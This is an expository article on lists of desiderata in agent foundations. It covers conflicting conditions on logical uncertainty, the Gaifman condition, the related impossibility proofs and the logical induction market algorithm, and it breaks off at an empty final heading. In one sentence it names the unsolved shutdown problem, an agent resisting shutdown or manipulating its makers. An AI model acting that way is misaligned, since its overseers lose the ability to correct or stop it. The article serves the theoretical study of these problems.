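# Desiderata lists in agent foundations and how often their conditions conflict

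## What a list of desiderata is and what can become of it

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of what ideal reasoning and choice would be for an artificial agent. Typical questions are how much confidence a reasoner should have in a mathematical claim that nobody has proved yet, and what sort of goals would lead a capable machine to let its makers switch it off. Much of the work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Researchers in the field often start by listing conditions that a good reasoner or agent should meet, before anyone knows whether anything meets them, and then look for something that does. Each condition is called a desideratum (plural desiderata).

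In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explained why researchers list desiderata. They were studying logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. For example, a person who knows exactly how to compute pi can still have no idea what its 87,653rd digit is. Nobody could say what a satisfactory theory of such uncertainty would look like. Listing desiderata is "a common tactic" in that position, because one can at least study which conditions on the list belong together and which clash. Their list has seventeen entries, and they trace at least one back to Pascal.

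### From an informal goal to a theorem

A researcher names an informal goal, lists conditions for it and restates each condition mathematically. The researcher then looks for a construction or an impossibility theorem. A construction is an explicit object, such as an algorithm or a utility function, with a proof that it meets the conditions. An impossibility theorem proves that no object of a stated class meets them all. Researchers who find an impossibility theorem usually try a weakening, which replaces a condition with a less demanding one (for example, "in the limit" instead of "exactly"), and search again.

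Restating the conditions formally takes a lot of judgement. Most people would agree that a reasoner with no way to predict the far digits of pi should give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. But Garrabrant and colleagues say the general principle is hard to state formally, and they point to two separate attempts. People who accept the same condition in English can formalize it differently and prove different things about it.

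Lists like these fit the way MIRI chose its problems. MIRI (2015) described looking for problems it could not solve even if the challenge were far simpler. One example was programming a computer the size of Jupiter solely to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible. Nobody knew how to write that program, so a lack of computing power could not be the whole difficulty. MIRI's favourite comparison was with chess, which Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every line of play, given an impractically long time, and in 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. MIRI wanted the equivalent of Shannon's paper for general reasoning.

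Shannon, though, knew what counted as winning at chess. Logical uncertainty has no agreed definition of success, so researchers use a list of desiderata instead. In MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) conceded that it was not yet clear which properties were desirable, or even possible, for the starting probabilities a reasoner gives to logical sentences.

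People also add to a list when they find solutions they dislike. *Unbounded analysis*, an essay on solving problems with unlimited computing power, gives the example of an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals. An easy solution is for the agent to simulate the successor exactly and check what it does. But then the agent has to be larger than its successor, which rules out the interesting case of an agent that improves itself. The essay recommends stating what is wrong with the easy solution as a new desideratum, in this case that the agent must be able to approve a successor without knowing each of its actions in advance. According to the essay, one warning sign is a paper that was too easy to write.

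It is unclear how far to trust the intuitions behind a list of desiderata. *Agent foundations* (Alex Altair, 2025) describes the field as not really maths and not really science. On the classical picture, the axioms of mathematics need not reflect reality, while scientific theories are validated by successful predictions. A list of desiderata leads to ordinary theorems, but no obvious experiment would show whether it was the right list. In the comments on the 2018 forum post *My take on agent foundations*, the post's author compares desiderata to data points and a criterion that captures them to a hypothesis, while admitting that the data are sparse and noisy. Another participant objected that people have different philosophical intuitions, and that having good ones is part of being good at philosophy. The comparison is still useful because it suggests that a proof that three desiderata conflict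 may just mean that one of them was a bad data point.

### Conditions that clash only together

Conditions are jointly satisfiable when at least one object of a stated class meets all of them at once. The mention of a class matters, as a small example makes plain. Take all rankings of three options, a, b and c. A ranking is transitive (if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z) and never puts an option above itself. Now ask for a above b, b above c, and c above a. Any two of these requests are compatible:

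- The order a, b, c puts a above b and b above c.
- The order b, c, a puts b above c and c above a.
- The order c, a, b puts c above a and a above b.

No ranking can put a above b, b above c and c above a, because the first two conditions put a above c, which rules out the third. The three conditions can be met together in a different class, that of agents that pick one option from each pair offered and whose picks need not form a ranking. Such an agent can pick a over b, b over c and c over a.

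Checking conditions two at a time shows little about whether a whole list is consistent, because a conflict can involve three or more conditions. Seventeen conditions make 136 pairs, 680 triples and 131,071 non-empty subsets in all, and any of them could contain a conflict. Garrabrant and colleagues report two conflicts in their list, one among three conditions and one among four. Probably no one has checked the remaining subsets one by one, so the lack of a known conflict is weak evidence that a list is consistent.

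A construction is much stronger evidence that conditions are compatible. If one object meets twelve conditions, all 4,095 non-empty subsets of them are compatible. *My take on agent foundations* values the algorithm in *Logical Induction* mainly for this reason. The algorithm is hopelessly slow, but it proves that the criterion can be satisfied, and a loose collection of desiderata comes with no such proof.

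### Utility and Dutch books

The best-known success of the method predates the field. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern listed conditions on preferences between gambles, including transitivity, and proved that an agent whose preferences meet them all chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome. No utility function can produce the circular preferences above, because each option would need a higher expected utility than itself.

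A second tradition supports probability theory with Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the bettor, that together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a bettor who assigns probability 0.51 to a claim and 0.51 to its negation. This bettor will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. Together the tickets cost $1.02 and pay $1 whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti drew on this kind of argument to defend the view that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability.

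Requiring a bettor to be safe from every bookie is too high a standard for logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues note, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, that a bookie can guarantee a profit by knowing just one logical fact that the bettor does not. Only a bettor who knows every logical fact is safe, so anyone who wants to keep the idea has to weaken the standard.

### Arithmetic, programs and limits

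Most results on logical uncertainty concern Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. A sentence is a theorem if it can be proved from the axioms, and refutable if its negation is a theorem. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that, if the axioms are consistent, some sentences are neither. The language of arithmetic can also express facts about computer programs, such as whether a given program stops on a given input, so it is a reasonable testing ground for reasoning about machines.

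A function is computable if some program always stops and outputs the right value. A weaker standard requires only that a program output an endless series of guesses that converges to the right value. The program need not indicate how close any guess is. Probabilities that a program can approximate in this way satisfy computable approximability.

The difference between the two standards shows up in sentences about all numbers. A Π1 ("pi-one") sentence has the form "for every x, F(x)", where a program can check F for any particular x. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form. A program can guess "true" and switch to "false" if it finds a counterexample, so its guesses will end up right. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that F(x, y)". The twin prime conjecture has this form because it claims that beyond every number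 there is a pair of primes that differ by 2. If a search for y has failed so far, it may not have gone far enough, and no program's guesses end up right on every Π2 sentence.

No program can compute the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, or even approach it by guesses in the limit. Alfred Tarski proved in 1933 that no formula in the language of arithmetic defines this set, and every set that a program can compute or approach in this way has such a formula.

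### The method at work on one small list

Suppose the informal goal is a reasoner whose confidence agrees with proof. Take as the class all ways of assigning numbers from 0 to 1 to the sentences of Peano arithmetic, and ask for three things:

1. Every theorem gets 1.
2. Every refutable sentence gets 0.
3. A program computes the numbers.

As with the rankings, any two of these conditions are compatible. Assigning 1 to every sentence satisfies conditions 1 and 3, and assigning 0 to every sentence satisfies conditions 2 and 3. If the axioms are consistent, assigning 1 to every theorem and 0 to every other sentence satisfies conditions 1 and 2, though no program computes this assignment.

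All three together are impossible, because the theorems and the refutable sentences are recursively inseparable, which means that no program that always stops can answer 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence, even if it may answer either way on the rest. To prove this, for any program p, let s(p) be the sentence "p, run on its own text, stops and prints 0". If p does stop and print 0, a record of the run amounts to a proof of s(p), so s(p) is a theorem. If p stops and prints 1, the record refutes s(p).

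Suppose a separating program Q existed. Build a program D that takes the text of any program p, runs Q on s(p) and prints Q's output. Then run D on its own text. If D prints 1, then s(D) is refutable and Q should have output 0. If D prints 0, then s(D) is a theorem and Q should have output 1. Q is wrong either way, so no such Q exists. But a program that computed the probabilities on the list could be turned into a separating program by outputting 1 whenever the probability is above one half and 0 otherwise, so no program can compute them.

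Rounding does not help, because numbers accurate to within 0.1 would still separate the two sets. A useful weakening therefore has to give up any known bound on the error. The conflict disappears if "a program computes the numbers" is replaced with "a program approximates them in the limit". Garrabrant and colleagues describe how to approximate numbers that meet the revised list. A program starts every sentence at 0, goes through all possible proofs in turn, and moves a sentence to 1 when its proof appears, so each number changes at most once.

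This object is nearly worthless as a reasoner. It gives probability 0 to every claim about a far digit of pi until a proof arrives, although one of the ten possible digits has to be right. If a sentence is neither provable nor refutable, it and its negation both stay at 0 forever, even though "one or the other" is a theorem and gets 1. That breaks coherence, which requires probabilities to agree with logic: theorems get 1, contradictions get 0 and the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims add up. Requiring coherence in the limit rules this object out, and an algorithm that Abram Demski published in 2012 meets that stricter condition. Recognizing patterns well before the proofs arrive, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the real trick, is harder still.

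### Four outcomes

Once a list is in circulation, it may stay unsettled for years. When it can be classed at all, it falls under one of these heads:

1. An object meets every condition. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions on preferences belong here, as does the small list above after its weakening.

2. An object meets some of the conditions, and a proof puts the rest out of reach. *Logical Induction* is the nearest case, though an untidy one. Its algorithm meets twelve of the seventeen conditions, and a proof shows that one more is incompatible with conditions among the twelve. It also misses two others, with no proof offered that they are unattainable, and its standing on the last two is unclear.

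3. A proof establishes a conflict, and nobody has found a replacement that the field accepts. The main candidate is the shutdown problem, the problem of designing a useful agent that shuts down when its makers tell it to and does not manipulate whether they do. Soares and Fallenstein knew of one partial solution and did not consider it fully satisfactory.

4. Nobody has made the conditions formal, so there is nothing to prove either way. Soares and Fallenstein posed naturalized induction, learning about the world by an agent that is itself a physical part of it, as a set of open questions: which environments contain the agent, which of them count as simple, and how to score its guesses. Five years later Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, still called their treatment of such agents an informal survey, and wrote that they could not say even in theory what optimization is for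 an agent of this kind.

These classes describe a list's status at a given date. An impossibility theorem covers one class of objects and one formal version of each condition, so changing either can reopen the question of whether the conditions can be met together.

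## Which conditions on logical uncertainty conflict

Eisenstat (2015), in *Notes for the next MIRIxUW workshop*, mentioned an overview by Soares and Fallenstein with eight desiderata, and proposed checking which of them each existing proposal met. The following year, Garrabrant and colleagues listed seventeen in *Logical Induction*, having expanded the list mostly by drawing on older work. Many of their entries go back to the statisticians I. J. Good and Leonard Savage, the logician Haim Gaifman and the philosopher Ian Hacking. The last column of the table gives the early or main sources that *Logical Induction* names.

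| No. | Condition | What it asks | Traced to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computable approximability | A program produces the probabilities and refines them over time | Good, 1950 |
| 2 | Coherence in the limit | The beliefs that the reasoner converges to agree with logic | Gaifman, 1964 |
| 3 | Approximate coherence | Beliefs roughly agree with logic at finite times too, before the proofs arrive | Good, 1950; Hacking, 1967 |
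| 4 | Learning of statistical patterns | Without better information, probabilities match how often similar claims are true | Savage, 1967 |
| 5 | Calibration | About 30% of the claims at probability 30% turn out true | Pascal |
| 6 | Non-dogmatism | No claim stays at 0 or 1 without a disproof or a proof | Carnap, 1962 |
| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | Every consistent set of axioms that a program can list has, as a whole, a probability above 0 | Demski, 2012 |
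| 8 | Universal inductivity | With unlimited time, the reasoner predicts sequences about as well as Solomonoff's ideal, uncomputable predictor | Solomonoff, 1964 |
| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Good, 1950; Glymour, 1980 |
| 10 | Introspection | A reasoner who knows something also knows that she knows it | Hintikka, 1962 |
| 11 | Self-trust | The reasoner expects her later beliefs to be more accurate than her present ones | Hilbert, 1902 |
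| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice | Hacking, 1967; Eells, 1990 |
| 13 | Gaifman inductivity | Belief in a Π1 sentence approaches certainty as the reasoner sees all its instances hold | Gaifman, 1964 |
| 14 | Efficiency | The algorithm runs fast enough to use | Aaronson, 2013 |
| 15 | Decision rationality | The reasoner spends its computing time on the claims that matter for a decision | Savage, 1967 |
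| 16 | Counterpossible questions | The reasoner has sensible answers to questions like "what if Fermat's last theorem were false?" | Cohen, 1990 |
| 17 | Use of old evidence | A new theory gains support from familiar facts that it explains | Glymour, 1980 |

Some desiderata are more tentative than others. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that introspection is desirable, since it is unclear where the regress should stop (for example, whether a reasoner must know that she knows that she knows).

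Some pairs of conditions on the list seemed incompatible at first but turned out not to be. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reported that over a year its researchers had found one method for approximate coherence and another for statistical patterns, but had trouble getting both at once. The logical induction algorithm later met both conditions. The year of failed attempts was therefore poor evidence of a conflict, and only a proof could have shown that the conditions conflict.

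Both conflicts that Garrabrant and colleagues report have been proved. The first is that no reasoner can combine computable approximability, coherence in the limit and Gaifman inductivity (1, 2 and 13). The second, which they credit to Will Sawin and Abram Demski, is that computable approximability, non-dogmatism and Gaifman inductivity (1, 6 and 13) are incompatible with even a very weak form of coherence.

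### Learning from instances

Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, argue from an example about black ravens. Suppose a reasoner treats the colour of each raven as a separate coin toss. After a million black ravens, the probability that the next one is black is still one half. The probability that all ravens are black starts at 0 and stays there, whatever the reasoner observes.

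The Gaifman condition, in its full form, prevents part of this. It requires the probability of "for every x, F(x)" to equal the limit of the probability of "F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n)" as n grows. Say the starting probability that all ravens are black is 0.1. After n black ravens, it rises to 0.1 divided by the starting probability that the first n are black. If that divisor falls towards 0.1, as the Gaifman condition requires, the probability that all ravens are black approaches 1. If the divisor levels off at 0.2, that probability never passes one half. Hutter and colleagues proved that a reasoner can confirm every universal hypothesis of a broad class exactly when its starting probabilities satisfy the Gaifman condition and no hypothesis in the class starts at 0.

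When the divisor levels off at 0.2, the surplus 0.1 is the probability that a non-black raven exists but is not raven 0, raven 1 or any other raven on the list. This sounds odd for ravens, but the axioms of arithmetic cannot exclude the equivalent for numbers. A model of some axioms is a structure in which they are all true, and Peano arithmetic has many. The standard model contains just 0, 1, 2 and so on, while the non-standard ones also contain elements larger than all of these. A claim can hold for every ordinary number and fail for one of these larger elements. The Gaifman condition requires such cases to have probability zero, which turns out to be very demanding.

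### The full condition leaves no uncertainty

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a theory of inductive probability to have a language rich enough for science and probabilities that are in some sense accessible, ideally computable. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that the Gaifman condition makes these two requirements incompatible if the language includes arithmetic.

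Take any assignment of probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic that is coherent with Peano arithmetic and satisfies the Gaifman condition. The proof works upwards from simple sentences:

1. Calculation settles a sentence without quantifiers, such as 2 + 3 = 5. It gets 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
2. Now take a sentence "there is an x such that G(x)", where every instance of G already has probability 1 or 0 according to its truth. If some instance G(k) is true, the sentence follows from it and gets 1. If no instance is true, then "G(0) or … or G(n)" gets 0 for every n, and the Gaifman condition makes the limit 0 as well.
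3. A sentence "for every x, G(x)" is equivalent to the negation of a "there is" sentence, so its probability also matches its truth.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 covers sentences with any number of quantifiers. An assignment meant to express uncertainty therefore gives 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

No program's guesses can converge to such a list of probabilities. If they did, "the guesses for sentence s converge to 1" would be a formula of arithmetic that picks out exactly the true sentences, and by Tarski's theorem no such formula exists. The same argument rules out every assignment that a formula of arithmetic can define, whether or not a program can approximate it, so replacing computable approximability with a looser standard of definability in arithmetic would not help.

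### The weaker condition on the list

Condition 13 is weaker because it covers only Π1 sentences. A reasoner could be certain of every true Π1 sentence and still be unsure about the twin prime conjecture, which has one more quantifier. Its probabilities would then not define truth, so Tarski's theorem would not apply directly.

The conflict with conditions 1 and 2 remains. Garrabrant and colleagues state it without proof, but we can prove it with a variant of the earlier self-referential program. If a reasoner met all three conditions, we could build a program D that takes the text of any program p and displays 0 or 1, changing the display as it runs. D follows the reasoner's successive guesses at the probability of the sentence "p, run on its own text, settles on 0". It displays 1 when the guess is above 2/3, displays 0 when it is below 1/3, and otherwise leaves the display unchanged. Because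 the guesses converge, they can move from above 2/3 to below 1/3, or back, only finitely often, so D always settles on 0 or 1.

Now run D on its own text, and call the sentence "D, run on its own text, settles on 0" s.

- Suppose D settles on 0. Then for some stage N, "from stage N onwards, D displays 0" is true. This is a Π1 sentence, because a program can check any single stage, so by condition 13 it gets probability 1. It implies s, so by coherence s gets 1 too. The guesses therefore end up above 2/3, and D settles on 1.
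- Suppose D settles on 1. Then for some N, "from stage N onwards, D displays 1" is a true Π1 sentence and gets probability 1. It contradicts s, so s gets 0. The guesses end up below 1/3, and D settles on 0.

Both cases are absurd, so no such reasoner exists. However, any two of the three conditions are compatible. Giving every sentence probability 1 meets conditions 1 and 13. Giving true sentences probability 1 and false sentences probability 0 meets conditions 2 and 13. Demski's 2012 algorithm meets conditions 1 and 2.

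### What happens one quantifier up

The conflict remains even if much less coherence is required. According to MIRI's *New report*, Sawin and Demski proved, in a report on work from a July 2013 workshop, that certainty about true Π1 sentences, together with some plausible coherence properties, forces arbitrarily low probabilities on some short, true Π2 sentences (the "for every x there is a y" kind).

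The basic argument uses only two coherence conditions. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, and a "there is" sentence is at least as probable as each of its instances. Every false Π2 sentence has a counterexample, some number n for which no y works. "No y works for n" is a true Π1 sentence, so it gets probability 1. "There is an x for which no y works" must then also get probability 1, so its negation, the Π2 sentence, gets 0.

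Suppose every true Π2 sentence ended up with probability 1/100 or more. A program could then answer "true" whenever the reasoner's current probability for a sentence was above 1/200 and "false" otherwise, and its answers would end up right on every Π2 sentence, which no program can achieve. So some true Π2 sentence ends up with probability less than 1/100, and the same argument works for any other positive threshold.

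A slightly longer argument shows that some true Π2 sentence must get probability exactly 0. Suppose instead that every true Π2 sentence had positive probability. Each true sentence would then have a witness, consisting of a threshold above 0 and a stage after which the guesses stay above that threshold. Each false sentence also has a witness, namely a number x with no matching y. A program can eventually rule out any incorrect witness of either kind. It could therefore list all the candidates for a given sentence, always answer according to the first one not yet ruled out, and eventually settle on the right answer. No program can do this for every Π2 sentence, so the supposition is false.

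A non-dogmatic reasoner may not leave a true sentence at probability 0, because true axioms cannot disprove it. If the reasoner updates by Bayes' theorem, it can never raise a probability from 0.

A reasoner can satisfy the weak form of coherence used here if it gives up non-dogmatism. For example, it could converge to the truth on sentences with at most one block of quantifiers. For more complex sentences, it could assign probability 1 to those that begin with "there is" and 0 to those that begin with "for every", after rewriting negated sentences in one of these forms. This reasoner becomes certain of every true Π1 sentence but rejects every Π2 sentence, including the true ones.

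Full-strength non-dogmatism conflicts with Gaifman inductivity whether or not a program can approximate the probabilities. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) states this form of non-dogmatism as a theorem about its algorithm: in the limit, any sentence that the axioms do not prove has a probability below 1. One such sentence is "no number encodes a proof of a contradiction from the axioms of Peano arithmetic". It is a Π1 sentence, it is true if the axioms are consistent, and Gödel showed that in that case the axioms do not prove it. Gaifman inductivity requires its probability to approach 1, while non-dogmatism requires the limit to be lower, so conditions 6 and 13 conflict in these versions. Sawin and Demski's theorem is still informative because it needs only the weaker condition that no true sentence has probability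 0 in the limit.

It is not obvious that a good reasoner should satisfy Gaifman inductivity here. Every instance of the consistency sentence is provable, so there is plenty of evidence for it. But a reasoner that knows only the axioms and their consequences has no proof that the axioms are consistent, so a little doubt seems reasonable. The case for certainty is much stronger if the reasoner already knows that "number" refers only to ordinary numbers.

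### From truth to provability

Mercier and colleagues respond by giving up the Gaifman condition. They start from a 1982 framework by Gaifman and Marc Snir, which is limited to models whose objects are exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on. In these models, "there is an x such that G(x)" is true exactly when G(n) is true for at least one number n. Its probability must then be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of G(0), ..., G(n) is true. The fixed domain and the ordinary rules of probability therefore already imply the Gaifman condition, so dropping the condition has no effect if the domain stays the same.

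Gaifman and Snir knew that their probabilities were undefinable, so they required definability only for simple empirical sentences, whose probabilities determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this leaves out arithmetic, which was the reason for wanting a rich language.

If the conditions use provability in place of truth and require only ordinary coherence with Peano arithmetic, they again allow non-standard models, and the Gaifman condition no longer follows.

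The following procedure produces probabilities that meet these requirements. It goes through all sentences in some order and accepts each one unless the axioms and the sentences accepted so far refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. Every accepted sentence gets probability 1 and every other sentence gets 0. No program can decide whether a refutation exists, but a program can assume there is none and revise its choices if it finds one. The probability it assigns to each sentence changes only finitely often, so the probabilities are computable in the limit.

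A reasoner that assigns only probabilities of 0 and 1 cannot learn, since conditioning on anything it considers possible changes nothing. Mercier and colleagues therefore average several such assignments, each built on different empirical assumptions. Suppose two assignments have equal weight, and the first raven is black in one and white in the other. Seeing that the raven is black then moves all the weight to the first assignment.

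They also prove that no program can compute such probabilities to a known accuracy, for much the same reason as in the small worked example earlier. Nor can a program approach them all from below, with guesses that only ever rise. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so a rising lower bound on the negation's probability would give a falling upper bound on the sentence's. The sentence's upper and lower bounds would then converge on the right value, and the gap between them would limit the error, so the program could compute the probability to a known accuracy.

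Mercier and colleagues call probabilities that are computable only in the limit "wholly unsatisfying", because at any finite time the current guess could be far too high or too low. Fourteen years earlier, Demski's algorithm had also produced probabilities computable only in the limit. Mercier and colleagues cite neither that algorithm nor *Logical Induction*, so the two groups seem to have reached this level of computability independently. The complaint is reasonable, and several of the seventeen desiderata, including approximate coherence, exist to constrain beliefs before the limit. Mercier and colleagues instead suggest no longer requiring certainty about every theorem. One might require only that an agent who has learned A, and has learned that A implies B, be certain of B.

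### Keeping the Gaifman condition

Hutter and colleagues instead chose a prior, or starting assignment of probabilities, that fully satisfies the Gaifman condition but that no program can approximate.

The construction uses separating models. Roughly, a model is separating if every universal claim that is false in it has a counterexample that the language can name. The construction lists all sentences that are true in at least one separating model and chooses one such model for each. The i-th model gets weight 1/(i(i + 1)), so the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true. Every sentence on the list has a positive probability because it is true in the model chosen for it. The Gaifman condition holds because every chosen model is separating, so a universal claim is true in it if all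 the claim's named instances are.

Hutter and colleagues also considered the stronger demand that every sentence with a model get a positive probability. They found that this can conflict with the Gaifman condition, since some sentences are true only in models with counterexamples that no term names. They removed the conflict by restricting the demand to sentences with separating models. This restriction weakens non-dogmatism, and keeping condition 13 would require a similar weakening.

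Building the prior requires knowing which sentences have separating models, and no program can decide that. Hutter and colleagues described an agent that would use the prior to reason about ravens, but they called the agent fictitious and left open how to approximate it. A year later, Sawin and Demski proved a theorem that implies the prior has no computable approximation, as Garrabrant and colleagues note.

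The prior is also hard to use for logical uncertainty. Once the reasoner takes the axioms of arithmetic as given, the step-by-step argument of Mercier and colleagues applies, and every true sentence of arithmetic gets probability 1. This leaves no uncertainty about the twin prime conjecture or the far digits of pi, although the prior can still assign intermediate probabilities to empirical claims, such as those about the colour of ravens.

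## How logical induction meets twelve conditions at once

Unlike Hutter and colleagues, Garrabrant and colleagues gave up the Gaifman condition. They designed their algorithm to meet only conditions 1 (computable approximability) and 12 (approximate inexploitability), then proved that formal versions of conditions 2 to 11 follow.

### Probabilities as prices

In logical induction, a reasoner has to trade on her own probabilities. Each sentence of arithmetic has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Her probability for the sentence is the price at which she will buy or sell the share. If she gives Goldbach's conjecture 75%, anyone can buy a share from her or sell her one for 75 cents. She posts new prices every day, and a program must be able to compute them.

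A slow theorem prover publishes theorems over time. In the standard example, by day n it has published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A good reasoner's prices should move in the right direction long before a proof appears.

Traders bet against the reasoner. A trader is a program that takes the day number n and outputs orders to buy or sell shares. The orders may depend on all prices so far, including today's. The program can run longer each day, but its running time must stay below some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³.

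To see how well a trader is doing, we need to value its shares in sentences that nobody has decided yet. A plausible world labels every sentence "true" or "false" in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything published so far. The trader's cash and shares have a definite value in each plausible world. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

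Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover publishes the sentence on day t, the trader has risked at most 50 cents a day until then, and afterwards gains 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or disprove. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B, and the prices of A and B are 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total, and once the prover publishes "A or B", the twenty shares together are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

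A market is a logical inductor if it satisfies the logical induction criterion, which requires that no polynomial-time trader exploits it. This is weaker than the old Dutch book standard because it covers only bookies who run in polynomial time, and it allows the reasoner to lose money to them as long as the losses stay bounded.

### A price for the digits of pi

Suppose the market prices "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 50 cents on every day n. A trader who sells one share per digit collects 50 cents each time and pays out $1 when the digit is a 7, which happens about one time in ten. The average gain is about 40 cents per share, so the trader makes about $400 over 1,000 digits, and the total grows without limit as trading continues.

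The trader's possible losses must also have a limit. If digits take a long time to check, a trader who sells every day accumulates more and more undecided bets, and in some plausible world all of those digits are 7s. The trader can avoid this by selling a new share only after the theorem prover has settled the last one. The gains then grow more slowly but still without limit, so a logical inductor can't keep the price at 50 cents. A seller would still make about 5 cents a share if the price kept returning to 15 cents, and a buyer could profit in the same way if it kept returning to 5 cents. The price therefore has to converge to 10 cents.

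A program can compute the nth digit of pi in polynomial time, so a trader could work out the answer, and the price on day n would have to approach $0 or $1 rather than 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use digits whose positions grow as fast as the Ackermann function, so traders soon become unable to compute them. The price of 10 cents then depends on the assumption that no efficient trader can find a pattern in these digits, even using the market's prices. The price for each digit still goes to $0 or $1 once the prover reaches that digit.

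### How the algorithm sets prices

Traders see the day's prices before they trade, so it is not obvious that any computable prices can withstand every trader. For example, a trader could buy the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" whenever its price is below 50 cents, and sell it otherwise. The sentence is true whenever the trader buys it and false whenever the trader sells it, so the trader profits at any price.

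Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by requiring each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 cents must then do neither at some price in between.

"Logical Induction" uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to set prices for many sentences at once. By this theorem, every continuous map from a cube to itself has at least one fixed point, which the map leaves in place. The paper's map raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. At a fixed point, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so neither trade can make a profit.

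This handles a single trader. The algorithm combines all of them into one:

1. It lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, and cuts off any program that exceeds its limit. Trader number k joins on day k.
2. For each whole number b, it makes a copy of each trader with a budget of b dollars. It scales down the copy's orders where necessary, so that the copy never loses more than b dollars in any plausible world.
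3. It pools all the copies, giving trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2^(k+b). With these weights, the copies' losses can never add up to more than $2.
4. On each day n, it searches through lists of prices until it finds one at which the pool gains at most 1/2^n dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such a list exists.

The pool's total gain is therefore less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is $1. Suppose some trader exploited the market. Its losses would be bounded, so one of its copies would have a large enough budget to trade exactly as it does. The pool would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains, while everything else in the pool lost at most $2. The pool's gains would then have no upper limit, which contradicts the $1 limit, so no trader exploits the market.

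### From inexploitability to coherence

Garrabrant and colleagues derive each of the other conditions by supposing that it fails and describing an efficient trader that would profit from the failure without limit.

To prove coherence in the limit (2), "Logical Induction" first shows that every price converges. Suppose a sentence's price falls below 40 cents and rises above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader who repeatedly buys one share below 40 cents and sells it above 60 cents gains at least 20 cents each time and never holds more than one share. This trader exploits the market, so the price must converge.

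The limits also have to agree with logic. If the price of a theorem settled at 95 cents, a trader could wait for the prover to publish the theorem and then buy a share every day, for a guaranteed profit of about 5 cents each. Similarly, if the price of a refutable sentence stayed above zero, a trader could wait for the refutation and then sell a share every day.

Finally, suppose the axioms prove that A and B can't both be true, but the prices of A, B and "A or B" settle at 30, 40 and 80 cents. A trader can sell a share of "A or B" for 80 cents and buy one share each of A and B for 70 cents in total. Once the prover has published that A and B are exclusive, the payouts cancel in every plausible world, and the trader keeps 10 cents a day. This works even if neither A nor B is ever proved or disproved. By a 1964 theorem of Gaifman's, limits that pass these three tests form a coherent probability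 distribution.

### Calibration

Calibration (5) requires that about 80% of the sentences priced at 80 cents be true. Suppose the market prices infinitely many sentences in some list at about 80 cents, the theorem prover eventually decides all of them, and in the long run only 60% are true. A trader should be able to profit by selling them. Selling one at a time is risky because the sentences that come up just after a bet settles might be unrepresentative.

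The trader can instead sell a small fraction of a share in each sentence of a long batch, so that the fractions add up to one share. It waits until the prover has decided the whole batch and then starts a much longer one. A few early batches may lose money. But once the batches are long enough, about 60% of the sentences in each are true, so a batch brings in about 80 cents and costs about 60. The trader's gains then have no upper limit, which contradicts the criterion.

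This argument assumes that the proportion of true sentences settles down, which it may not. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each cluster are all true if a particular distant digit of pi is even, and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give every sentence 50%. But each cluster is much larger than all the earlier ones together, so the proportion of true sentences keeps swinging up and down, and a sensible reasoner looks badly calibrated most of the time. For lists like this, the theorem guarantees only that the proportion comes close to the price again and again.

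A reasoner can also fake calibration by assigning 80% to some claims she is sure of, to make up for others she overrates. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove something stronger. If an efficient rule, which may use the sentences' prices, selects some of the sentences, and the proportion of truths among them converges, then their average price can't differ from that proportion by at least some fixed margin forever.

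### The other conditions

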